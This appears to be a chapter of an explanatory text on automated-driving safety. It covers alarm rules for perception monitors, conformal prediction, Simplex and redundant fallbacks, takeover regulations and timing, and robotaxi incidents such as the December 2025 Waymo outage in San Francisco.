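A simpler way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. In the example above, suppose that each error lasts for at least two decisions and that successive alarms are independent. Two false alarms in a row then occur once in 10,000 correct decisions instead of once in 100. The detection rate falls from 95% to 90%, but a million decisions produce about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms are real.

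Successive frames are not independent, however. A reflection in a puddle that causes a false alarm is probably still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of repeating, the rule removes only half of them. About 5,000 remain, and fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

Missed errors are also correlated across frames, so an error the monitor cannot recognise may go undetected however many frames it checks. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested this by shifting the reported position of every object by a constant distance. Checking the objects' motion over time did not reveal the shift, but comparing the objects with sensor data did if the shift was large enough.

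Yu and colleagues tried several rules on 92 plans from Alpamayo 1.5, of which 25 did not match the model's stated reasoning. The plans came a tenth of a second apart:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms that were correct | Mismatches caught |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 58% | 88% |
| Two flags in a row | 88% | 60% |
| Three flags in a row | 85% | 44% |
| Two flags out of three | 54% | 76% |
| Three flags out of five | 47% | 68% |

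Requiring two flags in a row cut the false alarms from 16 to 2, but the monitor missed seven more mismatches. Requiring a third flag removed neither of the remaining false alarms, and the monitor missed another four mismatches. The voting rules were worse than a single flag on both measures. The counts are small, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether acting on the alarms made the driving safer.

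The time available to react limits how long a car can wait before responding. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) treats a wrong or missing object as persistent if it lasts for at least 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames cover the critical reaction time of about half a second. Ten frames take a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres.

### Conformal prediction

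Engineers can use conformal prediction to calculate a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the probability that a new error exceeds it, rather than choosing one by trial and error. Suppose they have measured nine errors of a steering controller and will soon measure a tenth. If all ten arise under the same conditions, each is equally likely to be the largest. The tenth therefore has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the largest of the first nine, whatever the distribution of the errors.

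Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, used the method to predict how far a damaged car would stray from its planned path. They simulated 20,000 lane changes of a research vehicle that can steer, drive and brake each wheel separately. In most of them, they limited the steering or the torque of some wheels. The procedure has four steps:

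1. Train a neural network on 16,000 of the lane changes to predict a lower limit, lo, and an upper limit, hi, for the largest sideways deviation, y.
2. Run the network on n = 2,000 other lane changes, the calibration set, and give each a score s = max(lo − y, y − hi). The score is positive if y is outside the predicted interval and negative if it is inside.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a 99% guarantee, α is 0.01 and k is 1,981. Call this score q.
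4. For each new lane change, extend the predicted interval by q at both ends.

The new interval then contains the true deviation with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(lo − q ≤ y ≤ hi + q) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, although the intervals will then be wide. It does require the calibration samples and the new sample to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. If the calibration runs were on dry roads and the new one is on ice, the new score is more likely to be among the largest, and the ranking argument fails.

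On the remaining 2,000 simulated lane changes, the intervals came close to their coverage targets, achieving 99.1% for a target of 99%, 93.7% for 95%, and 88.4% for 90%. Such shortfalls can occur because the guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, so coverage with any particular set can fall below the target.

The vehicle can use these intervals to decide which manoeuvres its condition still permits. In one example, it is travelling at 50 km/h when it finds a stopped car in its lane. Its front right wheel can turn through only about 2% of its normal range, and it has 41 cm to spare on each side during a lane change. For a lane change with accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the model with the 95% target predicts a deviation of at most 24 cm, so the vehicle may change lanes. The model with the 99% target predicts up to 53 cm, so the vehicle must stop behind the car. In the simulation,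 the deviation was 19 cm. Schubert and colleagues do not settle which level of certainty is right.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each kind of damage, so an interval can meet its target while being less reliable in hard cases than in easy ones. Schubert and colleagues compared predictions with simulated deviations for the undamaged vehicle and five examples of damage, at five acceleration limits each. With the 95% target, the predicted upper limit was below the simulated deviation in three of the 30 cases, all with severely restricted steering. A few chosen examples can't establish how often the limit is too low.

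In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the method to perception, using the same collection of runway images as Dario and colleagues. A later stage of the landing system needs the corners of the runway, so the detected box should contain the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues calibrated a margin for each of the box's four sides, allowing each side a quarter of the permitted error rate. When the target was 70%, 74% to 77% of the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway. But the margins do not help when the detector misses a runway entirely.

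Engineers can use the same ranking argument to set a monitor's threshold. With 99 recorded failures, they can set it at the fifth-lowest suspicion score among them. A new failure of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. This does not limit the number of false alarms, and the 5% bound does not cover new kinds of failure, because they are not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

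### When conditions change after calibration

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured the effects of an unlucky calibration set and of changed conditions. They used 1,000 calibration images to build lists of possible labels for photographs, with a target of including the right label 90% of the time. Over 1,000 repetitions, the lists contained the right label 90.1% of the time on average, but only 55% of the calibration sets reached the target. A stricter choice of k raised that share to between 90% and 100%, while the average list grew from 1.8 labels to between 2.0 and 2.7. When they added heavy noise to the photographs without recalibrating, the ordinary lists contained the right label only 50% of the time.

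They also predicted where road users would be six seconds later, assuming constant speed and direction. Around each predicted position, they drew a circle calibrated to contain the true position 90% of the time. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore would have made little difference, because the prediction errors in the two cities were nearly the same size. But circles calibrated on vehicles driving straight contained the true positions of only 66.9% of turning vehicles.

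Long and colleagues restored the coverage with methods that allow for a limited change in conditions. The radius grew from 20 metres to between 30 and 37 metres, which is more than the width of most roads. A better predictor than one that assumes constant speed would need smaller circles. Engineers using any of these methods must state in advance how large the change can be, and Long and colleagues describe estimating this limit from data as an open problem.

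Other researchers try to calibrate for the new conditions without collecting labels there. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own guesses as labels for new images. They prove a lower limit on coverage that depends on the classifier's original error and the size of the change. Their method also produces larger sets of possible answers. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a generative model to produce data for the new environment and add a margin for the difference between generated and real data.

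An alarm that detects changes in the data does not show whether the coverage guarantee has failed. In a case study based on the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports coverage near the 90% target during validation, but between 12% and 100% afterwards, depending on the task. Two standard tests for changed data raised the alarm for every task, so they could not distinguish harmless changes from those that severely reduced coverage.

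A car can also change the conditions by acting on its calibrated predictions. If it leaves more room because its prediction intervals are wide, other drivers may move into the gap, and their behaviour then no longer matches the calibration data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes collecting new data with the cautious controller in use, recalibrating, and repeating until the intervals stop changing.

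## Designing the reduced modes and the backup

An alarm makes a car safer only if the car can then do something less dangerous than carrying on, such as driving more slowly, switching to a second driving system or stopping. Designers have to prepare that response in advance. Each response depends on the alarm coming in time, and many also depend on knowing which part has failed.

### Switching channels or changing plans

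A classic solution is to build two channels. In Törngren and colleagues' 2018 design, a nominal channel senses the surroundings, plans a path and follows it. A supervisor channel contains two more MAPE-K loops, of which one monitors the nominal channel and the other is a reduced version of that channel. The supervisor's knowledge store holds safety constraints, and an analysis module switches between normal and reduced driving.

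In their 2020 survey, Nolte and colleagues object that this design seems able only to switch channels, because the supervisor's findings don't inform the nominal channel's decisions. If the rear radar fails, for example, the car can't just stop changing lanes and otherwise drive as before.

Carr's design places MAPE-K loops beside the driving components, with higher loops managing lower ones, and all of them share stored models of the vehicle's capabilities, goals and plans. Losing the radar could therefore change what the car plans to do. Carr demonstrated the design only in a simple simulation, where it affected nothing but the vehicle's speed.

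Nolte and colleagues think a vehicle needs both options. Changing the plan can take seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. Some errors need a much faster correction, which may require a separate fallback layer.

Switching to another channel is easiest when a failed part stops sending messages, because the other channel can detect their absence and take over. Engineers call a part that fails this way fail-silent, a term Stolte and colleagues found in many of the papers they reviewed. Despite the similar name, a silent failure of a learned model is nearly the opposite, because the network keeps sending well-formed lists of objects that are wrong.

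Duplicate hardware does not catch the network's own errors. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) describes the lockstep arrangement, in which two identical processors run the same software and one checks the other at every clock cycle. This check can reveal a faulty processor, but if the network misses a pedestrian, two healthy processors running it on the same image will both miss the pedestrian and the check will find nothing wrong.

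Some designs leave out detection. According to Nolte and colleagues, a set of proposals for fault-tolerant vehicles by Ishigooka and colleagues assumes that faults can be detected but doesn't detail the monitoring.

### The Simplex pattern

In the Simplex pattern, a complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine while a simple controller that engineers can trust stands by. A switch can hand control to the simple controller without an alarm from the complex one. Weiss and colleagues quote the pattern's motto, "using simplicity to control complexity". The pattern is attractive for learned models because engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch.

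For a car with a learned planner and a simple braking controller, one cycle could work like this:

1. The planner proposes a path and a speed.
2. The switching logic takes the estimated positions and speeds of the car and the objects around it. It calculates whether the braking controller could still stop the car in time if the car followed the proposal for one more cycle.
3. If it could, the car follows the proposal. If not, the braking controller takes over.

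With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The logic lets the planner continue while the nearest obstacle is safely beyond that distance and brakes before the gap becomes too small, so the car can still stop whatever the planner proposes.

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated positions. If the perception network misses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the estimate shows an empty road, so the proposal passes the check and the switch does not fire. Even if some other alarm forced a switch, a braking controller that used the same estimate would not brake for the pedestrian. Simplex therefore protects a car from errors in its learned planner, but not from errors in its learned perception. To protect against perception errors, the simple side needs its own way of detecting obstacles.

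### What Zoox and Waymo have built

Robotaxi companies have published some details of their backups. Zoox (2021) described a "robot monitor" that tracks the condition of the vehicle's hardware and software. If a sensor degrades, the monitor can have it cleaned, or slow or stop the vehicle. The vehicle is symmetrical and normally drives in either direction, so the monitor can also restrict it to the direction in which the bad sensor matters less.

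The robot monitor runs on two motion units with separate power systems. Each unit can coordinate steering and speed and constantly checks the other for failures. The vehicle also has two batteries and two powertrains, wired so that either battery can power either motor. If the front battery and the rear motor fail, the rear battery can power the front motor.

Waymo (2017) reported backups for steering, braking, power and computing, along with thousands of checks every second. Its newest hardware runs two computing systems in parallel, and either can take over, Fox News reported in August 2026. According to the same article, Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles after some of its robotaxis drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Such backups can't prevent this problem, because it was caused by how the system handled changing road conditions rather than by a computer failure.

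Waymo and Zoox also both use a separate check for collisions. Zoox (2026) describes an extra layer that examines the main system's planned path with "its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene. Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo's Backup Systems* lists independent collision avoidance among Waymo's backups. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless called parts of Zoox's approach, including this checker, "genuinely unusual".

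A checker like this addresses the weakness of Simplex because it does not rely on the main network to determine what is on the road. How independent it is depends on how it works. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes the collision avoidance system as running parallel to the main AI and processing raw sensor data with a mixture of geometric algorithms and deep learning. A geometric algorithm can detect a solid obstacle without classifying it, so it can detect a man carrying a mattress even if he resembles no pedestrian in the training data. The deep-learning part could share blind spots with the main network, and fog or dirt on a sensor could affect both systems.

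Detecting an obstacle is also not always enough, because the software can still mispredict how the obstacle will move. In 2025 Zoox recalled its software because of what the recall report published by NHTSA described as an "inaccurately confident prediction". The problem arose above 40 mph, when another car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The software might predict that the car would continue into the lane, plan its path accordingly, and be unable to respond in time. A monitor that relied on the confidence of the prediction would have accepted it. At 40 mph, a vehicle with the reaction time and braking assumed above needs about 50 metres to stop, so a checker that waited until a collision was imminent could reduce the speed of the impact but might not prevent it.

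### When both channels fail together

The value of a second channel depends on how often it fails in the same situations as the main one. Suppose each of two perception channels misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both channels fail together once in a million encounters. If one miss in ten has a cause that makes both channels fail, such as low sun, they fail together about once in 10,000.

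| Share of each channel's misses that are common to both | Encounters per million in which both miss the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |

With 10% of failures in common, nearly all the remaining failures are shared. Even if engineers removed all the other errors from the second channel, about 100 failures per million would remain. Using a different kind of sensor or algorithm would help more than improving the existing one. The second channel also adds its own false detections. If each channel reports a nonexistent pedestrian once in 1,000 cases, and these errors are independent, the car brakes for no reason in about two of every 1,000 cases.

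Some designs use the backup only after a monitor raises an alarm. The car then fails if the monitor misses the error, or if it catches the error and the backup fails too. Let p be the main channel's error rate, r the share of its errors that the monitor catches, and b the probability that the backup fails in those cases. The rate of unhandled failures is

p(1 − r) + p × r × b

With p at one in 1,000, this gives:

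| Errors the monitor catches | Backup fails in those cases | Unhandled failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 51 |
| 95% | Never | 50 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 95% | 1 in 10 | 145 |

Out of 51 failures, making an already good backup perfect removes one, while a better monitor removes 40. But a monitor strict enough to catch 95% of errors can keep the car in its backup mode most of the time, as TRIM would.

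There is little evidence on how far such errors overlap. Zoox's description of its collision checker gives no figure for how often the checker and the main system are wrong about the same scene. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues allows a rough calculation for monitors. Its three monitors caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the detector's errors. Together they caught 48%, close to the 51% expected if their successes had been independent, perhaps because they used very different information. Two networks trained on the same pictures are less likely to come so close to independence, given the agreement that Li and colleagues found within ensembles.

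### Choosing a reduced mode

A car can respond to a problem in several ways, and each of them suits only some failures:

| Response | When it helps | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The car detects people late | The car never detects them |
| Restrict the operational design domain (ODD) | Engineers know the conditions in which the car is weak | The car can't recognise those conditions |
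| Move software to another computer | A computer has failed | The software is wrong on every computer |
| Pull over | The car can still perceive the roadside and steer | Its perception is unreliable |
| Stop in the lane | The car can no longer drive | Traffic approaches fast from behind |

A slower car is more likely to stop in time when it detects a hazard late. Suppose a degraded camera first detects a pedestrian 20 metres away. A car travelling at 30 km/h can stop within about 15 metres, but one travelling at 50 km/h would hit the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. If the camera never detects the pedestrian, the lower speed only makes the collision less severe. On a motorway, a very slow car is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

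Pulling over can be harder than ordinary driving, since the car may have to cross a lane and find a free space beside the road. The capabilities it needs for this must keep working after the failure. A white paper by several carmakers and suppliers, cited by Nolte and colleagues, requires these capabilities to maintain a certain level of performance until the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition.

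Engineers have no standard method for matching responses to failures. Schubert and colleagues held workshops on how their project's prototype vehicles should adapt when performance dropped. They found the discussions valuable, but they did not find a simple way to derive the responses systematically within their process for choosing performance indicators.

### Relaxing the requirements

In *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, Chu and Garlan (2024) replace the fixed list of modes with requirements that can loosen and tighten. They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. When visibility is low, the vehicle should get within 10 metres of the pipeline in 5 seconds, but up to 15 seconds is acceptable. Its thrusters should supply more than 100 newtons, but can drop to just above 50 if necessary.

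The method writes each requirement as a formula about measured quantities over time, so software can calculate how far the vehicle is above or below it. If the thrust is 110 newtons now and will be 80 a second later, the vehicle misses the 100-newton requirement by 20, but would meet a 70-newton requirement by 10. After a failure, a solver uses a model of the vehicle and the water to predict the results of possible actions, and looks for the smallest relaxation that would let some sequence of actions meet the requirement. Here, lowering the requirement to just under 80 newtons would be enough. When conditions improve, the same solver looks for the strictest requirement that the vehicle can meet again.

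Chu and Garlan compared their method with an existing one that uses actions fixed in advance, such as diving a set distance after losing sight of the pipeline. Over 100 random scenarios, the vehicle inspected an average of 86 metres of pipeline with the new method and 50 metres with the old one, although the new method's results varied more. The new method added 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, which fitted within the vehicle's half-second cycle but would be slow for emergency braking. In fewer than 2% of the adaptation cycles, the solver found no solution.

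Checking continuously whether a requirement is still achievable would take too much computation, so the method responds only to listed events, such as a thruster failure or low visibility. Like older designs, it therefore has difficulty with unlisted failures. Chu and Garlan also say that it does not suit safety-critical requirements, such as avoiding collisions, because these are not negotiable. A car could use it to relax its arrival time or the smoothness of the ride, but not its distance from a pedestrian.

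### Sharing computers

Backup software needs a computer to run on. Under active redundancy, a second copy of every critical program runs all the time, which is expensive. Weiss, Weichslgartner and colleagues, in *Fail-Operational Automotive Software Design Using Agent-Based Graceful Degradation*, keep the second copy inactive and let it take computing time from less important programs when needed. Their example has three control units. If the critical program controls the brakes and the other two play music and show a map, the procedure is as follows:

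1. **Allocation.** The map program runs on unit 1, the music player on unit 2 and the brake program on unit 3.
2. **Reservation.** An inactive copy of the brake program goes into the memory of unit 2 and reserves the music player's computing time.
3. **Degradation.** Unit 3 fails. The copy on unit 2 starts and the music stops.
4. **Reconfiguration.** A new inactive copy goes to unit 1 and reserves the map program's computing time, so the car can survive another failure.

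The reservation determines in advance which programs will stop, so the car does not have to work this out in the critical moments after a failure. The copy must start before the fault can cause a hazard. It needs regular snapshots of the original's data to continue where the original left off.

In simulation, a later version of this method fitted about twice as many critical programs onto the same hardware as active redundancy did. In the 2023 study by Weiss and colleagues, it cut the extra computing needed for redundancy by 80% when the car ran a balanced mix of critical and non-critical programs. The critical programs were as reliable as with active redundancy, but the non-critical ones became less reliable. Designers who use the method should therefore class the runtime monitor as critical. Otherwise, a computer failure could also shut down the check on the perception network.

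The method assumes that a control unit has failed permanently and that the car has detected the failure. It does not protect against errors in the model, because a network makes the same mistakes on unit 2 as on unit 3. A snapshot could also transfer an error to the copy. If the original program had lost track of a pedestrian, the copy would start without that pedestrian.

### The wrong response to a real alarm

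The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows that a correct alarm can still lead to harm if the system misdiagnoses what happened. The taxi detected the collision but classed it as a side impact, so it pulled over. That is a sensible response to a side impact because it clears the lane, but it was the worst available response with a person under the car.

One remedy is to choose the response with the least expected harm across the diagnoses that remain possible. Suppose that moving the car with someone trapped underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane when nobody is there. If p is the probability that someone is trapped, staying put is better when 1,000p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 0.1%. After a collision near a pedestrian, a car would need very good evidence to conclude that p is below that figure. The taxi's software could not have estimated p reliably, because it was not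 tracking the woman. A simpler rule is to stay put after any collision unless separate evidence shows that the space around and under the car is clear. That rule can also cause harm, for instance if the car has stopped on a railway crossing.

The wheel slip that finally stopped the taxi was a mechanical measurement that did not depend on the cameras or the network, so measurements like it might provide separate evidence. Just after a collision, a car could treat unexpected resistance when it starts moving as a reason to stop at once, without identifying the cause.

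Stopping can also be the wrong response. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, partly crossed into the opposite lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. Whatever caused that stop, a fallback that only halted the vehicle would have left it in the same dangerous place. A design that treats stopping as always available must therefore also monitor where the vehicle stops.

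### Returning to normal

A system needs a rule for leaving a reduced mode. Without one, a single false alarm can end the trip, as in the driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues. But a car that returns to normal too readily may switch back and forth between modes and confuse the drivers around it.

Some papers reviewed by Stolte and colleagues require a system to stay in its safe state until a further event, such as an external reset. This suits a car that has stopped with a suspected brake failure, though someone then has to inspect it or authorise it to continue. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal by Koopman and colleagues that vehicles should occasionally perform manoeuvres to test their remaining capabilities. A car can check whether its brakes still work by applying them lightly, but it has no equivalent test for its perception network.

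Engineers often use two thresholds for conditions that come and go. A car might slow down when visibility falls below 100 metres and speed up again only when it rises above 130. If the measurement wavers between 95 and 105 metres, the car changes mode once, whereas with a single threshold at 100 metres it would change mode at every crossing.

Another option is to wait for a period without alarms, but its success depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor makes ten decisions a second, any alarm puts the car in the reduced mode, and the car returns to normal after 30 seconds without one. If false alarms are independent, the average results on a road with no real errors are:

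| False alarms per decision | Time in normal mode before a false alarm | Time in reduced mode after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 seconds | 194 seconds |
| 0.01% | 17 minutes | 30 seconds |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the car spends about 95% of its time in the reduced mode, because it rarely gets through 300 decisions without a false alarm. A shorter wait would let the car return sooner but make it change modes more often.

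A period without alarms is also weak evidence that the network has recovered. If the monitor detects an error in one frame but misses it in the frames that follow, the alarms stop while the error continues, and after 30 seconds the car returns to full speed.

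## Handing control to a person

A reduced mode can keep a car safe for a while, but often a person has to finish the trip or settle a question the car could not. Engineers call this transfer of control, or of a single decision, a handover. A driver in the car takes over all of the driving, while a remote employee may only answer a question. In both cases, the car must recognise its problem early enough, and the person must be free to respond.

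### The demand to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver may use the car's screens for other activities, but must stay belted in the seat and available to take over. The car checks that the driver is available by looking for at least two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds.

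When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The latest permitted moment depends on the cause:

| Cause | When the system must issue the demand |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | When the system detects it |
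| A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately after the system detects it |

The car keeps driving during the takeover demand. It gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and it shuts off any film or game on its screens. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

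The car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over. The road ahead may not stay safe for that long, because the system may detect an unplanned event late.

These figures come from the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023, and some details may have changed since. UN News (2026) reported that the UN adopted global rules for automated driving systems in general in June 2026. Regulation 157 was among the older regulations up for modification at the same meeting, according to the Council of the EU.

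### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 mph. The car prompted them to resume control in non-dangerous situations and set no deadline. When the drivers had no other task, their median time was 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26, long enough for a car at that speed to travel about 800 metres. When they were reading, the median rose to 6.1 seconds, with a range of about 3 to 21 seconds.

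*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They responded later when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes.

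Two of the meta-analysis's findings suggest that designers should allow more than 2.7 seconds for a takeover. Drivers were faster if they had already done one in the same experiment, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months without one. The average takeover time was also strongly correlated with the spread of times, so conditions that slow the typical driver tend to make some drivers very slow. A car that waited only for the average takeover time would often start braking just as the driver was about to take the wheel.

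### Hands on the wheel

Takeover time usually ends when the driver touches a control, but that is weak evidence that the driver has understood the traffic. Someone looking up from a film can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing that a motorcycle is in the next lane. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds, or well over a kilometre at 130 km/h, to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

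The United Nations rules partly distinguish holding the wheel from paying attention. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The car can check that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or that the driver's head is turned towards the driving task. The driver can also take over by steering against the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

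Where a driver is looking is better evidence of readiness than whether they are holding the wheel, but a driver can look at a motorcycle without judging its speed. The regulation therefore leaves some protection in place after the handover. Emergency braking must stay on, and a steering aid may fade out while the driver gets used to steering again. If the car detects that a driver's sudden input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input. This last protection depends on the car's perception, so it helps little if the handover happened because perception was failing.

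### A time budget at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres every second, so it covers 361 metres during a ten-second wait for the driver to take over. Braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. If the driver never responds, the car needs 524 metres to stop, measured from the start of the takeover request, and any delay in detecting the problem adds to that.

Suppose the lane markings end 600 metres ahead and the car could in principle detect this at once. A slow monitor, or one that waits for several alarms in a row, issues the demand later:

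| Delay before the demand | Time left for the driver before the car must brake | Where the car stops if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 seconds | 76 m before the markings end |
| 2 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 4 m before the markings end |
| 4 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 69 m after the markings end |

With two more seconds of delay, the car stops beyond the marked road instead of on it. The regulation allows the car to slow down during the demand, which recovers some of the distance. If it decelerates at 1 m/s² from the moment it issues the demand, it needs 396 metres to stop instead of 524. Even with a four-second delay, it would stop 59 metres before the markings end.

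An obstacle leaves the driver much less time. If the sensors reach 150 metres, the car is just over four seconds away when it first detects a stopped lorry, and many drivers in the study by Eriksson and Stanton would not yet have responded. The regulation therefore requires the car to avoid such collisions by itself. A handover can help when a problem is ten or twenty seconds away, but it cannot replace automatic braking.

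The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control, but the system does not detect a silent failure, so it issues no transition demand. A driver watching a film then has no reason to look up. At Level 2, a supervising driver might notice the error, but Level 3 removes that safeguard by allowing the driver to do something else.

A false alarm can be just as dangerous if the software responds by switching itself off. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarises the federal investigation. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position, and this shut down the driving software. The car had been able to drive until then, but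 it crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown, which is too little time for most people to take over.

### Advice and remote driving

A robotaxi has no driver on board, so human help has to come remotely. California's rules distinguish between remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time, and remote assistants, who give the car information or advice, or set it a new goal, while it continues to drive itself.

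A poor connection is more dangerous when a person drives the car remotely than when they only advise it. If a remote driver sees the road half a second late, a car travelling at 50 km/h has already moved seven metres. An assistant who tells a stationary car that it may pass a parked lorry can be several seconds late without causing a collision, because the car still monitors traffic as it moves. But the assistant's advice cannot make up for broken perception, so if the perception network cannot detect cyclists, a car that accepts the assistant's route may hit one.

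Waymo uses the second arrangement. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a car automatically contacts a remote team when it is unsure how to proceed. The operator signals the safest action but does not take control, and the car then typically continues.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can cross a junction with dead lights by treating it as a four-way stop. In some cases, however, a car first requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

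Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the company reported no notable problems at them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

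The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car drove on, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that the total also includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. The figure counts stops, and one car could make several, but some later accounts, including one from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

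The city's emergency services experienced the backlog from the other side, as SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records:

- **2:20 p.m.** The first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it before more units could arrive.
- **5:14 p.m.** An ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
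- **5:32 p.m.** Firefighters left for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city told operators of driverless cars to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocked one of the fire service's units. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Immobilised cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already in the street. SFMTA cautions that its records are incomplete and that it can be hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage itself.

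According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests that created a backlog. Some experts had at first suspected a lost mobile connection instead. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

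Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

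SFMTA describes a warning that came before the outage. One afternoon in June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How a queue stops a fleet

A hypothetical example shows how a remote team that copes easily on an ordinary day can fall far behind. A company has 800 cars and 20 operators, and each request takes an operator one minute. A car stands still from when it sends a request until an operator has dealt with it.

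The operators can handle 20 requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour. If each car sends one request per hour of driving, the fleet sends about 800 an hour. On average 13 operators are busy, and most cars get an answer immediately.

Now a power cut makes each car send a request after every six minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 133 requests a minute, but the 20 operators can handle only 20 a minute. The queue grows until only 120 cars are moving, because they send 120 / 6 = 20 requests a minute. The other 680 are stationary, and since the operators release 20 a minute, each stop lasts 680 / 20 = 34 minutes.

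| Driving time between requests | Operators | Cars moving | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 | about 787 | about 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 20 | 120 | 34 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 40 | 240 | 14 minutes |

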